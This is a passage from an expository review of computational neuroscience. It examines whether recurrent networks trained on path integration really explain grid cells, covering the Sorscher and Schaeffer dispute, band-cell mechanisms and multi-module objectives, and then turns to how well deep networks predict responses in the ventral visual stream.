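where *C* measures how similar the targets are at two positions. If identical place fields cover the floor evenly, *C* depends only on the displacement between the positions. The best maps are then plane waves, ripples that cross the floor in one direction. A wave with spatial frequency *k*, which means a wavelength of 2π/*k*, captures an amount proportional to |*p̂*(*k*)|². Here *p̂* is the Fourier transform of a single place field, which gives the strength of each frequency in the field's shape. The best hidden map therefore has the frequency that is strongest in the target.

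For a Gaussian bump of width σ,

$$\hat p(k) = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$$

which is largest at *k* = 0. A wave of zero frequency is the same everywhere, so the best single map has no pattern at all.

Subtracting a second Gaussian changes this. Take widths of 1 and 2, and let the two bumps enclose equal volumes. Then

$$\hat p(k) = e^{-k^2/2} - e^{-2k^2}$$

At *k* = 0 the two terms cancel, and at high frequencies both vanish, so the target keeps only a band of frequencies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

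$$e^{3k^2/2} = 4, \qquad k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 4} \approx 0.96$$

and a wavelength of about 6.5. The bumps are round, so a wave with this frequency is equally good in every direction, and so is any mixture of such waves. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice. Three waves with crests at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal lattice, whose spots are 2/√3 wavelengths apart, or about 7.5. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing.

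A network that has to avoid negative activity does better with a hexagonal pattern than a square one, because the hexagonal pattern dips less far below its mean. Two crossed waves of amplitude 1 form the square pattern, which ranges from −2 to 2. Three such waves, aligned so that their crests meet, form the hexagonal pattern, which ranges from −1.5 to 3. After both patterns are scaled to a variance of 1, the square one falls as low as 2 below its mean and the hexagonal one only 1.22.

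Sorscher and colleagues prove a more general version by expanding a penalty on negative activity in powers of *g*. The cubic term is the first that differs between the mixtures. It contributes only when the direction vectors of three waves sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length do that only if they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any nonlinearity that treats positive and negative activity differently can have the same effect.

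The theory also accounts for square grids. Only certain waves fit into a square box, and when the targets are broad, the long waves that fit best run parallel to the walls. This may be why Cueva and Wei found rectangular lattices in a square arena, although their network was trained to output coordinates rather than place-cell activity.

Small details of the target can remove the pattern. If the two Gaussians in the example have equal heights instead of equal volumes, the wider one encloses four times as much, and

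$$\hat p(k) = e^{-k^2/2} - 4e^{-2k^2}$$

The power is now 9 at *k* = 0 and only about 0.09 at the other peak, near *k* = 1.36, so the best map is flat again. With widths of 1 and 2, the strongest frequency is above zero only when the narrow bump is about 2.8 to 16 times as high as the wide one. A difference of softmaxes falls in this range almost automatically, because dividing each bump by its sum over all cells makes the two volumes nearly equal.

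The derivation doesn't involve velocity. Sorscher and colleagues trained three architectures on place-cell targets: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM like Banino and colleagues', and a single-layer network that doesn't path integrate. All three developed square lattices when the targets were broad bumps, irregular patterns when the targets had an inhibitory surround, and hexagonal lattices when the researchers also ruled out negative activity or weights.

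### What more than 11,000 networks learned

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks that learn to path integrate also develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the recurrent architecture, nonlinearity, optimiser, dropout, weight penalty, starting weights, random seed and output format. The networks output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or the activity of place cells with Gaussian or centre-surround fields. The researchers counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was under 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main comparison.

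According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), an announcement from the MIT institute to which Fiete belongs, nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and only about 10% of those showed grid-like activity. The output format made most of the difference:

| Target | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | No grids |
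| Gaussian place fields | No grids |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | No grids |
| Difference of Gaussians, heights in the range the theory allows | Grids very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | Grids at some widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with mixed widths and several fields per cell | No grids |

The equal-heights result exposed an error that Schaeffer and colleagues found in Sorscher and colleagues' earlier papers. Those papers described the targets as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code used a difference of softmaxes. Training on the targets as described would have produced no grids, as the calculation above predicts. The 2023 paper gives the softmax formula in its methods section.

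Schaeffer and colleagues then looked more closely at the range of heights that the theory allows. They found no lattices outside that range, as predicted, and most networks inside it scored no better than filtered noise. One of 1,086 runs in a denser search beat the scores that networks typically reached with a difference of softmaxes. In that run, the narrow bump was about 3.57 times as high as the wide one, fairly close to the ratio of 4 that gives equal volumes when one bump is twice as wide as the other. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

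Even with a difference of softmaxes, modest changes in the width of the targets could make the grids disappear. Where grids did form, their spacing rose with the width. Nearly every network had a single cluster of spacings, whereas the brain has several modules. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled networks trained with different widths, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 found in animals. Because the researcher chooses the width that determines the spacing, such a model can't predict the spacing in the brain.

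The last row of the table gives the result for more realistic place cells. A real place cell can have several fields of different sizes, and the population has more fields near walls, landmarks and rewards than elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each target cell one or more fields, with widths drawn at random between 6 cm and 1 m. The networks estimated position as accurately as before but had no grid cells.

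### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and four colleagues, including Nayebi and Yamins, whose theorems about matching units came up in the discussion of the contravariance principle, replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They objected to the suggestion that the earlier work had involved undisclosed fine-tuning. They maintained that their theory already covered the new results, because grids appear exactly where it predicts them. They also reported that grids still appeared when they changed the width of the difference-of-softmaxes targets, and released code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

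This defence has some force. The theory explains why Gaussian targets and equal heights should fail in a large arena, and a critic can't fairly count every failure a theory predicts as evidence against it. Sorscher and colleagues had also shown in their own experiments that different targets lead to different patterns.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that earlier papers had chosen improbable targets that lead to grids and then credited path integration with the result. They said this was their objection, rather than fine-tuning. In their view, the theory describes the frequencies in the targets and has little to do with path integration or how recurrent networks learn.

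They also tested whether network size could explain the disagreement. The reply had used networks of 4,096 units and checked target widths from 11 to 13 cm, while the 2022 sweep had used 1,024 units and covered 8 to 20 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units and found that the grids were still highly sensitive to width. Both results can be true, since grids may be stable close to a good setting and vanish further away.

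The code for Gaussian targets used a more complex LSTM network, similar to Banino and colleagues', with 50% dropout. This network's lattices were square, and they disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, although the network still path integrated well. In the simpler recurrent networks, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, with both ReLU and tanh activations. None of these networks had more grid-like units than filtered noise would give. Schaeffer and colleagues also cited independent work by Xu and colleagues, whose networks formed lattices from Gaussian targets only when the objective included an extra term.

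Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the networks prefer hexagons. Replacing tanh with the ReLU raised the scores for hexagonal symmetry, as the theory predicts, but it raised the scores for square symmetry even more, and individual networks contained units of both kinds. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained their networks 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had, so too little training is unlikely to explain the result.

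The theory's simplifications may account for these mismatches. It treats each hidden unit's activity as a fixed function of position, whereas a recurrent network has to learn to hold a position before its units can have stable maps. The version for many units also requires the product of any two units' maps, summed over the floor, to be zero, but both trained networks and brains contain many grid cells with nearly the same map. The analysis is most reliable for a single unit fitting a static target, which is very different from the networks in dispute.

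### What the experiments support

Separating three claims that the papers tend to conflate makes the dispute easier to judge. The first is that grids can arise in a network trained to path integrate. Sorscher and colleagues showed this for hexagonal grids, Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced it, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

A second claim is that grids arise generically, which could mean either that they appear with any random seed or that they appear with any reasonable design. Banino and colleagues' 100 retrainings test only the first meaning, because the targets and the dropout stayed the same. The sweep tests the second, and its results are strong evidence against the claim. The 10% figure is less informative than it seems, because there is no natural way to sample designs, and Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids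 before. A broader search might well have given a lower figure. The comparisons between targets are more informative, because each changes something specific and leaves the networks able to do the task.

The evidence is against the remaining claim, that path integration causes the grids. Thousands of networks path integrated without developing grids, so the task was not sufficient. It was not necessary either, because Sorscher and colleagues' single-layer network developed hexagonal grids without path integrating. Their grid-forming networks all had a centre-surround target and a ban on negative values. Sorscher and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the mere existence of grid cells does not imply path integration. Whether grid-like units do the integrating in networks that have them is a separate question.

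Place-cell targets could not have produced the lattice in Cueva and Wei's network, because it was trained to report coordinates. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids with Cartesian outputs, but the settings they list don't include Cueva and Wei's penalty on activity or their long periods of zero speed, so the sweep doesn't show that the earlier training setup fails. Cueva and Wei's result still doesn't support the claim that training on path integration causes grid cells to form, because the grids depended on the penalty and the shape of the lattice depended on the arena.

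The task does largely explain the lattice if it is defined as turning velocities into a centre-surround place code, and not just knowing where one is. This broader definition could be used to defend the original conclusion, but it leaves open why the brain would have such a code. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used recordings from place cells to test two of the theory's assumptions, that each cell has a centre-surround field and that the population covers space uniformly. They found evidence that neither is likely to be true.

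These results don't rule out a role for real grid cells in path integration. An animal's brain is constrained by energy, noise and the number of neurons in ways these networks are not, so the same task might have fewer workable solutions in a brain. If so, an explanation of grid cells would have to include those constraints as well as the task.

### Choosing targets after seeing the answer

Everyone who trained these networks already knew what grid cells look like. A team with that knowledge can try one design after another and stop when the units look right, perhaps without thinking of it as a search. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 10% chance of producing at least one grid-like unit, independently of the others. A team that tries 20 designs then has an 88% chance of finding one that works. If it publishes only that design, readers will see a network that developed grids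 when trained on a task, and they won't know about the other 19 designs.

It is hard to know what any team intended, but we can ask whether a design choice had a justification other than producing grids. The justification for the centre-surround targets is weak. They did not make the networks better at path integration, and real place cells don't appear to have the inhibitory surround. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as grid cells exciting the place cells whose fields are closest to the animal and inhibiting their neighbours. Nonnegative activity is much better justified, since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

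The 2019 theory also gives reason to think the choice of targets matters. It identifies which targets have their strongest frequencies in the right band, and Sorscher and colleagues' code used targets of that kind. The theory is a legitimate and useful explanation of what such targets do, but it is circular as evidence that path integration leads to grid cells, because the targets already contained the lattice's spacing.

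Schaeffer and colleagues also complain that the highlights, summary and introduction of the 2023 paper leave out the critical role of the targets. The highlights do attribute the grids to training on path integration with nonnegative firing, without mentioning the centre-surround targets. But a short description on the same page calls "center-surround outputs" essential, and the discussion names them as one of the two added constraints. A careful reader could have learned that the result depended on the targets, though probably not from the sentence in the highlights, which is the one most likely to be repeated.

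It is harder to use this kind of search to predict a result that isn't yet known. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is less powerful than prediction, because a network with many parameters can easily replicate a known result. Researchers also built the lattice into older models of grid cells, wiring the connections by hand, but those models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship to each other across environments and behavioural states, and later experiments confirmed this. Cueva and Wei suggested a similar test when they asked whether rats raised only in a square enclosure would have square grids.

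Schaeffer and colleagues propose that grids form when a network must path integrate and also spread its codes for different positions as far apart as possible. They report that training on these two demands produces grids with several modules, which the earlier networks lacked. It does so without place-cell targets, the most suspect part of the earlier training. But they too knew about grid cells and their modules when they chose the objective, so their proposal also needs to predict something that nobody has yet measured.

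## Grid cells: what the trained networks compute with

A unit can have a hexagonal firing map without helping the network track its position. The unit might add up the animal's movements, or it might only receive the result from other units that do. The firing map looks the same either way, so the dispute over place-cell targets could not settle which is true. To find out, researchers have to trace the velocity signal through the network, or remove units and check whether the network's position estimates get worse. They can then compare the results with a detailed account of how the brain might track position.

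### The attractor account of the brain

Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, described a network whose connections hold it in one of a continuous range of stable states, while the rat's velocity moves it from one state to the next. The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Arrange ten cells in a ring, and let each excite its neighbours and inhibit cells further away, so that activity gathers in a single bump. With no input the bump stays where it is, which gives the network a memory. If each cell stands for 5 cm of a corridor, the bump should move along by one cell when the animal walks 5 cm. After 50 cm it is back where it started, so each cell fires every 50 cm. Writing φ for the bump's position and λ for the distance that takes it once round the ring,

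$$\varphi_{t+1} = (\varphi_t + \Delta x_t) \bmod \lambda$$

Two more sets of cells move the bump. Each cell in the ring excites one partner that is more active when the animal moves right and another that is more active when it moves left. The rightward partner sends its output back to the ring one place to the right, and the leftward partner one place to the left. When the animal moves right, the stronger output from the rightward partners shifts the bump to the right.

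In two dimensions, the ring becomes a sheet whose opposite edges join, so a bump that leaves on one side comes back on the other. With suitable connections, each cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice. The partner cells are grid cells that also prefer a direction. Neuroscientists call these conjunctive cells and have found them in the entorhinal cortex.

In their review of theories of why grid cells exist, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) find strong support for this account. Experiments have confirmed the ring version in the fruit fly's sense of direction. In the entorhinal cortex, connections estimated from the timing of spikes show the shifted pattern the account requires. Removing a type of glutamate receptor from areas around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and impaired path integration.

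The journal eLife published the review with comments from three reviewers, who all thought it overstated the experimental case. One pointed out that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and that animals can still path-integrate to some extent in very large or three-dimensional spaces, where their grids are disrupted. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims. The measured connections are still unusually good evidence, because the model predicted them before anyone measured them.

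### Band cells do the integrating

Many trained networks contain band cells, which are active along parallel stripes across the floor. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Schøyen and colleagues found that band-like cells seem to do the path integration in a standard recurrent network, and that the network can track its position without its grid cells.

In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, Pettersen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different objective. They trained networks to preserve distances between nearby places while limiting how much the units could represent. A feedforward network that received positions and did no path integration developed grid-like units. A recurrent network that had to path integrate developed both grid-like and band-like units. When the researchers cut the velocity inputs to different groups of recurrent units, units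 with higher grid scores tended to contribute less to path integration.

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted a trained network's units by their firing maps and pruned the connections between the groups. Velocity information went first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then integrated it together, and the grid cells passed on the location.

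A band cell needs to keep track of movement in only one direction, so a ring like the one described above can do the job. Two rings are enough for the whole floor. Let **k**₁ and **k**₂ be two arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, which give the directions and frequencies of two sets of stripes. After a step **v**, each ring updates its own phase:

$$\varphi_1 \rightarrow \varphi_1 + \mathbf{k}_1\cdot\mathbf{v}, \qquad \varphi_2 \rightarrow \varphi_2 + \mathbf{k}_2\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

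A further unit could then compute

$$g = \cos\varphi_1 + \cos\varphi_2 + \cos(\varphi_1+\varphi_2)$$

The sum **k**₁ + **k**₂ has the same length as each arrow and lies 60 degrees from both, so *g* adds up the three waves that make a hexagonal lattice. The unit would get an excellent grid score, but deleting it would not stop either ring. This picture is simplified, but Dorrell and Whittington explain the trained networks in much the same way. The network splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, and the objective then produces grid cells from the bands.

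The ablations don't all measure the same thing. Cutting a unit's velocity input shows whether velocity enters the network there, but the unit might still help hold the position steady between movements. Chu and colleagues attribute part of the integration to grid cells, whereas Schøyen and colleagues' network could work without them. The studies agree that, unlike in the attractor account, velocity does not enter mainly through grid cells.

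On present evidence, brains and standard trained networks probably have similar maps but different mechanisms. The conjunctive cells and their shifted connections are evidence that the brain's grid cells move the bump themselves, and no trained network has been reported to path integrate with conjunctive grid cells. The brain might still use the networks' mechanism, since neuroscientists have reported band cells in animals, and Chu and colleagues propose a brain circuit in which band cells sit upstream of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington also lean towards different mechanisms, though they call the discrepancy an open question.

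### Which constraints give which code

Although the mechanisms don't match, the task might still explain the maps. Dorrell and Whittington compare codes that are optimal under different combinations of demands. In every code, activity can't be negative and has the same overall size at every position. They vary the number of neurons, whether the code must support path integration, and whether the objective rewards a linear or a nonlinear readout of position.

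| Neurons and objective | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Many neurons, either objective | Place cells | Place cells |
| Few neurons, linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Few neurons, nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

A network with enough neurons can simply give each position its own cells. With fewer neurons, it helps to reuse cells across positions. Ten cells can label ten positions if each position gets one cell, but up to 1,024 if each position gets its own combination. Recognising a combination requires a readout that responds to several cells being active together, which a linear readout can't do.

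A linear objective also rewards the wrong improvements. Suppose that the codes for two positions are a distance *d* apart. If each code has length 1, their similarity is 1 − *d*²/2. Moving one pair of codes from 0.4 to 0.8 apart lowers their similarity by 0.24, while moving another pair from 1.0 to 1.4 lowers it by 0.48. An objective that adds up similarities therefore gains twice as much from the pair that was already easy to tell apart. A nonlinear penalty such as

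$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

reverses this. With σ = 0.4, the first move lowers the penalty by 0.47 and the second by only 0.04, so training concentrates on positions that are still easy to confuse.

Path integration explains why the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell must be the one whose lattice lies a step further north. This rule works everywhere, whereas cells with randomly scattered fields would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Using several modules with different spacings increases the range of positions the cells can distinguish, and each module can still update independently. In one dimension, for example, the combined activity of modules with spacings of 30 and 50 cm repeats only every 150 cm.

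A module is an inefficient code for position alone, because its cells all fail to distinguish the same places. Dorrell and Whittington therefore treat the shifted copies as a sign of path integration. They note that distance-preserving objectives can give hexagonal maps without path integration, as in the feedforward network above, but that the resulting lattices tend to fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. This is a better argument for path integration than hexagons alone, although real modules aren't perfectly uniform. One reviewer cited recordings that show small differences in spacing and orientation within a module, and differences in peak firing rate between the fields of a single cell.

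The table also helps to explain why a network can path integrate without grid cells. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network in six simulated environments. They assigned each output unit a centre, the average of the places where it was active, and estimated the animal's position by averaging the centres of the active units. The output units became place-like, and the recurrent units responded mostly near boundaries. About half the output units were silent in the square arena, so the network apparently had units to spare, and the table predicts place cells under that condition. It doesn't predict the boundary cells, and the task was somewhat different, because this network also had to work out where it was from its movements within a known shape.

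### Several modules without place-cell targets

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, gave their network no position to report. They took a sequence of velocities and shuffled it many times, so that the resulting paths started and ended at the same places and often crossed on the way. The network's state *g* changed according to

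$$g_t = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(v_t)\,g_{t-1})\big)$$

where a second network turned each velocity into a full matrix of recurrent weights, and Norm rescaled the activity to length 1. The objective had four parts:

- separation, the penalty above, applied to pairs of positions more than a set distance apart;
- path invariance, which pulls together the codes for the same place reached by different routes;
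- capacity, which packs all the codes into as small a region as possible, leaving room for places not yet visited;
- conformal isometry, which makes small steps of equal length change the code equally in every direction.

Most units became periodic, with three distinct spacings in the example run. The training paths stayed within about 1.2 metres of the start, but the grids continued with unchanged spacing in arenas up to 4 metres wide. Several modules appeared throughout a search that varied the main settings by about half an order of magnitude. Removing the capacity term left a single module, and lowering σ produced place-like cells. The researchers used the network without the capacity term for their closest comparison with real modules, because it had enough cells of one spacing. Those cells shared an orientation and covered all the possible shifts evenly, and their joint activity lay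 on a torus, the surface formed by joining the opposite edges of a sheet.

This is the best evidence so far that several modules can arise without anyone putting a spacing into place-cell targets. It still took a good deal of design. The objective came from a list of mathematical advantages that theorists had found by studying the grid code, and its separation and invariance terms use the true distance between positions, which the network never sees. Schaeffer and colleagues list as open questions what determines the number of modules, the ratios between their spacings, and whether the lattices are square or hexagonal.

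The architecture also rules out a comparison of mechanisms. Velocity changes the weights directly, so no unit has to encode it, and Dorrell and Whittington point out that such a network can never contain conjunctive grid cells. The architecture can also enforce part of the objective. The network in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds in conformal isometry through a normalisation step, so it needs no extra loss term.

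### Fitting the function and the constraints together

One of the eLife reviewers objected to how researchers draw conclusions from this kind of modelling. A model can test what a circuit is for if biologists already know its constraints, or find the constraints under which grids appear if they already know its function. Researchers who try to infer both at once can adjust the constraints until their preferred function produces grids, even though another function might produce them under different constraints. The reviewer gave Sorscher and colleagues' networks as an example.

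Dorrell and Whittington rejected the division. They argued that a theory is the whole procedure that produces the predictions, and that nearly every theory has parameters to fit. If a theory yields grids only within a narrow parameter range, they considered it correct only within that range, and they wanted researchers to sweep the parameters and report the limits. They had never found the parameter sensitivity of Sorscher and colleagues' model as damaging as its critics did, since the brain could use the parameters that work. They rejected that model for other reasons, including that its targets don't match real place cells well.

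They are right that a narrow range doesn't refute a theory, but this doesn't really answer the reviewer's question of how much we can infer about function from grids. Path integration and preserving distances both produce grids, under different sets of constraints. If both sets can be adjusted, we can't use hexagonal maps alone to decide between the two. The theory has to correctly predict something that nobody used to choose the constraints. Dorrell and Whittington have some results of this kind. For instance, the same coding arguments imply that successive modules should sit at small angles to one another, and recordings show that they do.

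Another reviewer asked whether modules might exist for some other reason, since getting several of them required extra constraints. The authors replied that this was possible, but that they knew of no alternative explanation.

### Grid and place cells from sensory prediction

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed spatial targets altogether. They first connected a network that develops place-like units by itself to a second population that receives motion signals, in effect replacing hand-designed place-cell targets with learned ones. The second population developed stripes and irregular fields but no hexagonal lattices.

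Their successful model is a single network of 2,048 units. At each step it receives a noisy, partly masked sensory observation, along with the animal's speed and rotation, and predicts the next observation. Half the units get these inputs directly. The network obeys Dale's law, meaning each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. After training, the researchers counted 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. Over ten random seeds, the grid-like count varied much more (30.0 ± 19.2) than the place-like count (299.4 ± 4.9).

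Wang and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with different amounts of noise, masking and memory decay. Place cells appeared under nearly all settings. Grid-like patterns appeared mainly when the network had more internal noise, and did not form when too much of the input was masked. For this sweep they counted any unit with a grid score above 0.1, which is a very lenient threshold because random smooth maps can score well. The sweep is therefore better evidence about trends than about the number of true grid cells.

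The grids depended heavily on the constraints. The number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3 without Dale's law, and none met the standard criterion when the network had adjustable biases, which can replace inhibition between units. But grids still formed when the network received no motion signal, presumably because it could infer movement from the change in its observations. So a network may need some way to update its position to develop grids, but it doesn't need a separate velocity input.

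Without retuning, the model reproduced several effects known from animals. Place cells appeared before grid cells during training, and grids broke up when walls turned an open arena into a hairpin maze. The model also predicts that place fields will stay aligned between the open arena and the maze, which the original experiment didn't report. Earlier grid-cell networks mostly lacked predictions of this kind.

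### What is still missing

Dorrell and Whittington's theory now predicts that a nonnegative code will form several modules of aligned, shifted grids if it has to support path integration and separate many positions with few neurons. The theory is less successful in three dimensions, where theories of this kind usually predict regular lattices but recordings from flying bats show only local order. Wang and colleagues' network developed locally ordered fields in three dimensions, but it has only one module. Dorrell and Whittington think that three-dimensional grids may be sequences of two-dimensional projections.

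The ratio between spacings doesn't yet help to choose between models. It was about 1.4 to 1.7 in early measurements, and several theories predict a constant ratio in that range. But recording many modules at once is difficult, and a developmental model in which the ratio varies also seems to fit the data.

No model optimised for an objective has yet developed hexagonal maps, shifted copies, several modules and conjunctive cells together. Attractor models have produced hexagonal grids, conjunctive cells and several modules, but researchers design their connections instead of deriving them from a task. The optimised models that develop several modules have weights that depend on velocity, so they can't have conjunctive cells. Standard recurrent networks could have them, but they integrate with band cells instead and rarely develop more than one module. The architecture thus affects how a network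 updates its position estimate, even when the resulting maps look alike. Silencing only the conjunctive cells in an animal would test whether they move the activity bump in the brain. If they do, the grid map should stop keeping up with the animal's movements.

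## The ventral visual stream: what predicting brain responses shows

Neurons in the higher visual areas lack a response pattern as easy to recognise as a grid cell's firing map. One might respond strongly to most faces, a few chairs and one kind of fruit, and no short description covers all its responses. Researchers who compare these neurons with trained networks therefore usually measure how well a network's activity predicts the neurons' responses to new images.

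The ventral visual stream is the series of brain areas that people and monkeys rely on to recognise objects. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex, V1, and continue through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. V1 neurons respond mainly to edges. A simple readout of many IT neurons' activity can identify the kind of object in view even when its position, size and pose vary. V4 is intermediate and is IT's main source of input from the rest of the cortex.

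### From images to a score

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used a procedure that many later studies adopted. They showed two macaques 5,760 images for 100 milliseconds each. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes, on an unrelated background. They used electrodes to record from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, and averaged each site's firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They then gave the same images to a network and recorded the activity of every unit in one layer.

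The researchers then fit a linear map from the layer to the recordings. For each recording site, they use regression to find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best matches the site's responses to some of the images. They then fix the weights, predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. The layer's score for that brain area is the median correlation across all sites.

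No model can predict the recordings perfectly, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score given this variation. Researchers split the repeated showings of each image into two halves and correlate the average responses, which gives the reliability ρ after a correction for having used only half the data. If *r* is the correlation between predictions and recordings, the share of the repeatable variance that the model explains is

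$$\text{explained share} = \frac{r^2}{\rho}$$

Suppose ρ is 0.81. A model that captured everything repeatable in the recordings would correlate with them at 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A model with a correlation of 0.63 would explain 0.63²/0.81, or 49%, of the repeatable variance.

Like any regression score, this one can be high even if the layer as a whole does not resemble the brain area. Researchers also choose the images, the kind of regression and the layer, and they often choose the layer by trying every one and reporting the best score.

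### The case for brain-like stages

Yamins and colleagues' best network had four layers. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the repeatable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as any earlier model they tested. Its third layer explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer. They used neural data only to fit the final linear map, not to set anything inside the network.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network matched IT just because both distinguish faces from chairs, by trying to predict the recordings from the correct category labels alone. The labels predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, and they explained almost nothing in V4.

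They also generated thousands of simpler networks and compared their accuracy at recognising objects with their ability to predict IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks selected for accuracy. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT. Yamins and colleagues took these results to suggest that pressure to perform well had directly shaped the neural mechanisms of the visual cortex.

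The search did not isolate the effect of the task, though. Each simple network had random filters, and the search varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the region each unit responds to. Selecting for accuracy therefore also selected the architecture, and all the candidates were convolutional. Yamins and colleagues concluded that high accuracy and a hierarchical design together produce IT-like activity, and that neither is sufficient alone.

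Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, turned the procedure into a public ranking. A network's Brain-Score was the average of its scores for predicting V4 responses, predicting IT responses, and matching people's pattern of errors image by image. They stated their assumption that the networks most functionally similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". The rest of the evidence mainly concerns that assumption.

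### Different networks, similar scores

Brain-Score's own results already gave some reason for doubt. The scores below are correlations. BaseNet is the best of a family of small networks that the team built as a baseline.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseNet | 47.6% | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 |
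| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 |
| Reported ceiling | | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.497 |

PNASNet was far more accurate than BaseNet but predicted IT no better. Schrimpf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and overall Brain-Score among networks below 70% accuracy, but no significant correlation among those above 70%. In the Inception family, later versions were more accurate but had slightly lower Brain-Scores. Gokce and Schrimpf later found a similar plateau in neural scores across a much larger set of models, although agreement with human behaviour kept improving.

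If greater accuracy left fewer possible solutions, and the brain's was among them, the scores should have kept rising. They plateaued, so either the better classifiers had stopped getting closer to the brain's solution or the score could not measure the improvement. Schrimpf and colleagues noted that limits in their data could also cause a plateau.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tried to separate the contributions of architecture, training and fitting. They compared nine image classifiers, with 8 to 201 layers, to fMRI brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of similarity among images. For each network, they summarised every layer with 100 components and fitted a weight for each component. They tested the result on people and images they had not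 used for fitting.

The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained copies with random weights. Fitting improved the match by 124%. After training and fitting, all nine networks did about equally well, and depth had no significant effect. Training on ImageNet seems to give networks many of the features found in IT, but in the wrong proportions. The scans were also noisy, and one person's similarity pattern had a correlation of only about 0.4 with other people's. This low ceiling makes it hard to tell good models apart.

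Untrained networks do so well partly because of their architecture. Even random filters preserve a lot of information about an image, and a layer may have hundreds of thousands of them for the fitting procedure to combine. Before Storrs and colleagues fitted the components, only five of the nine networks had any layer that matched IT significantly better when trained. But a random network can get a respectable score without reproducing how the match changes from layer to layer in a trained one. The untrained networks' layers all matched IT about equally well, whereas the trained networks matched it best between half and three-quarters of the way through.

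The number of dimensions in a layer's activity matters too. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal components, a common measure of its effective dimensionality is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four components with equal variance give *D* = 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, *D* is about 1.06. Elmoznino and Bonner reported in 2024 that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict visual cortex better. This may not be an artefact, since the visual cortex may itself need a rich code. But many different algorithms could produce high-dimensional activity, so such activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

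Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions of network activity that best match the human brain are those shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This result can be consistent with the finding about dimensionality, because regression can use directions with little variance, which comparisons of similarity patterns are largely insensitive to. Soni and colleagues found that the choice of measure can change both the ranking of models and the layer that best matches each brain area.

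### Changing the task

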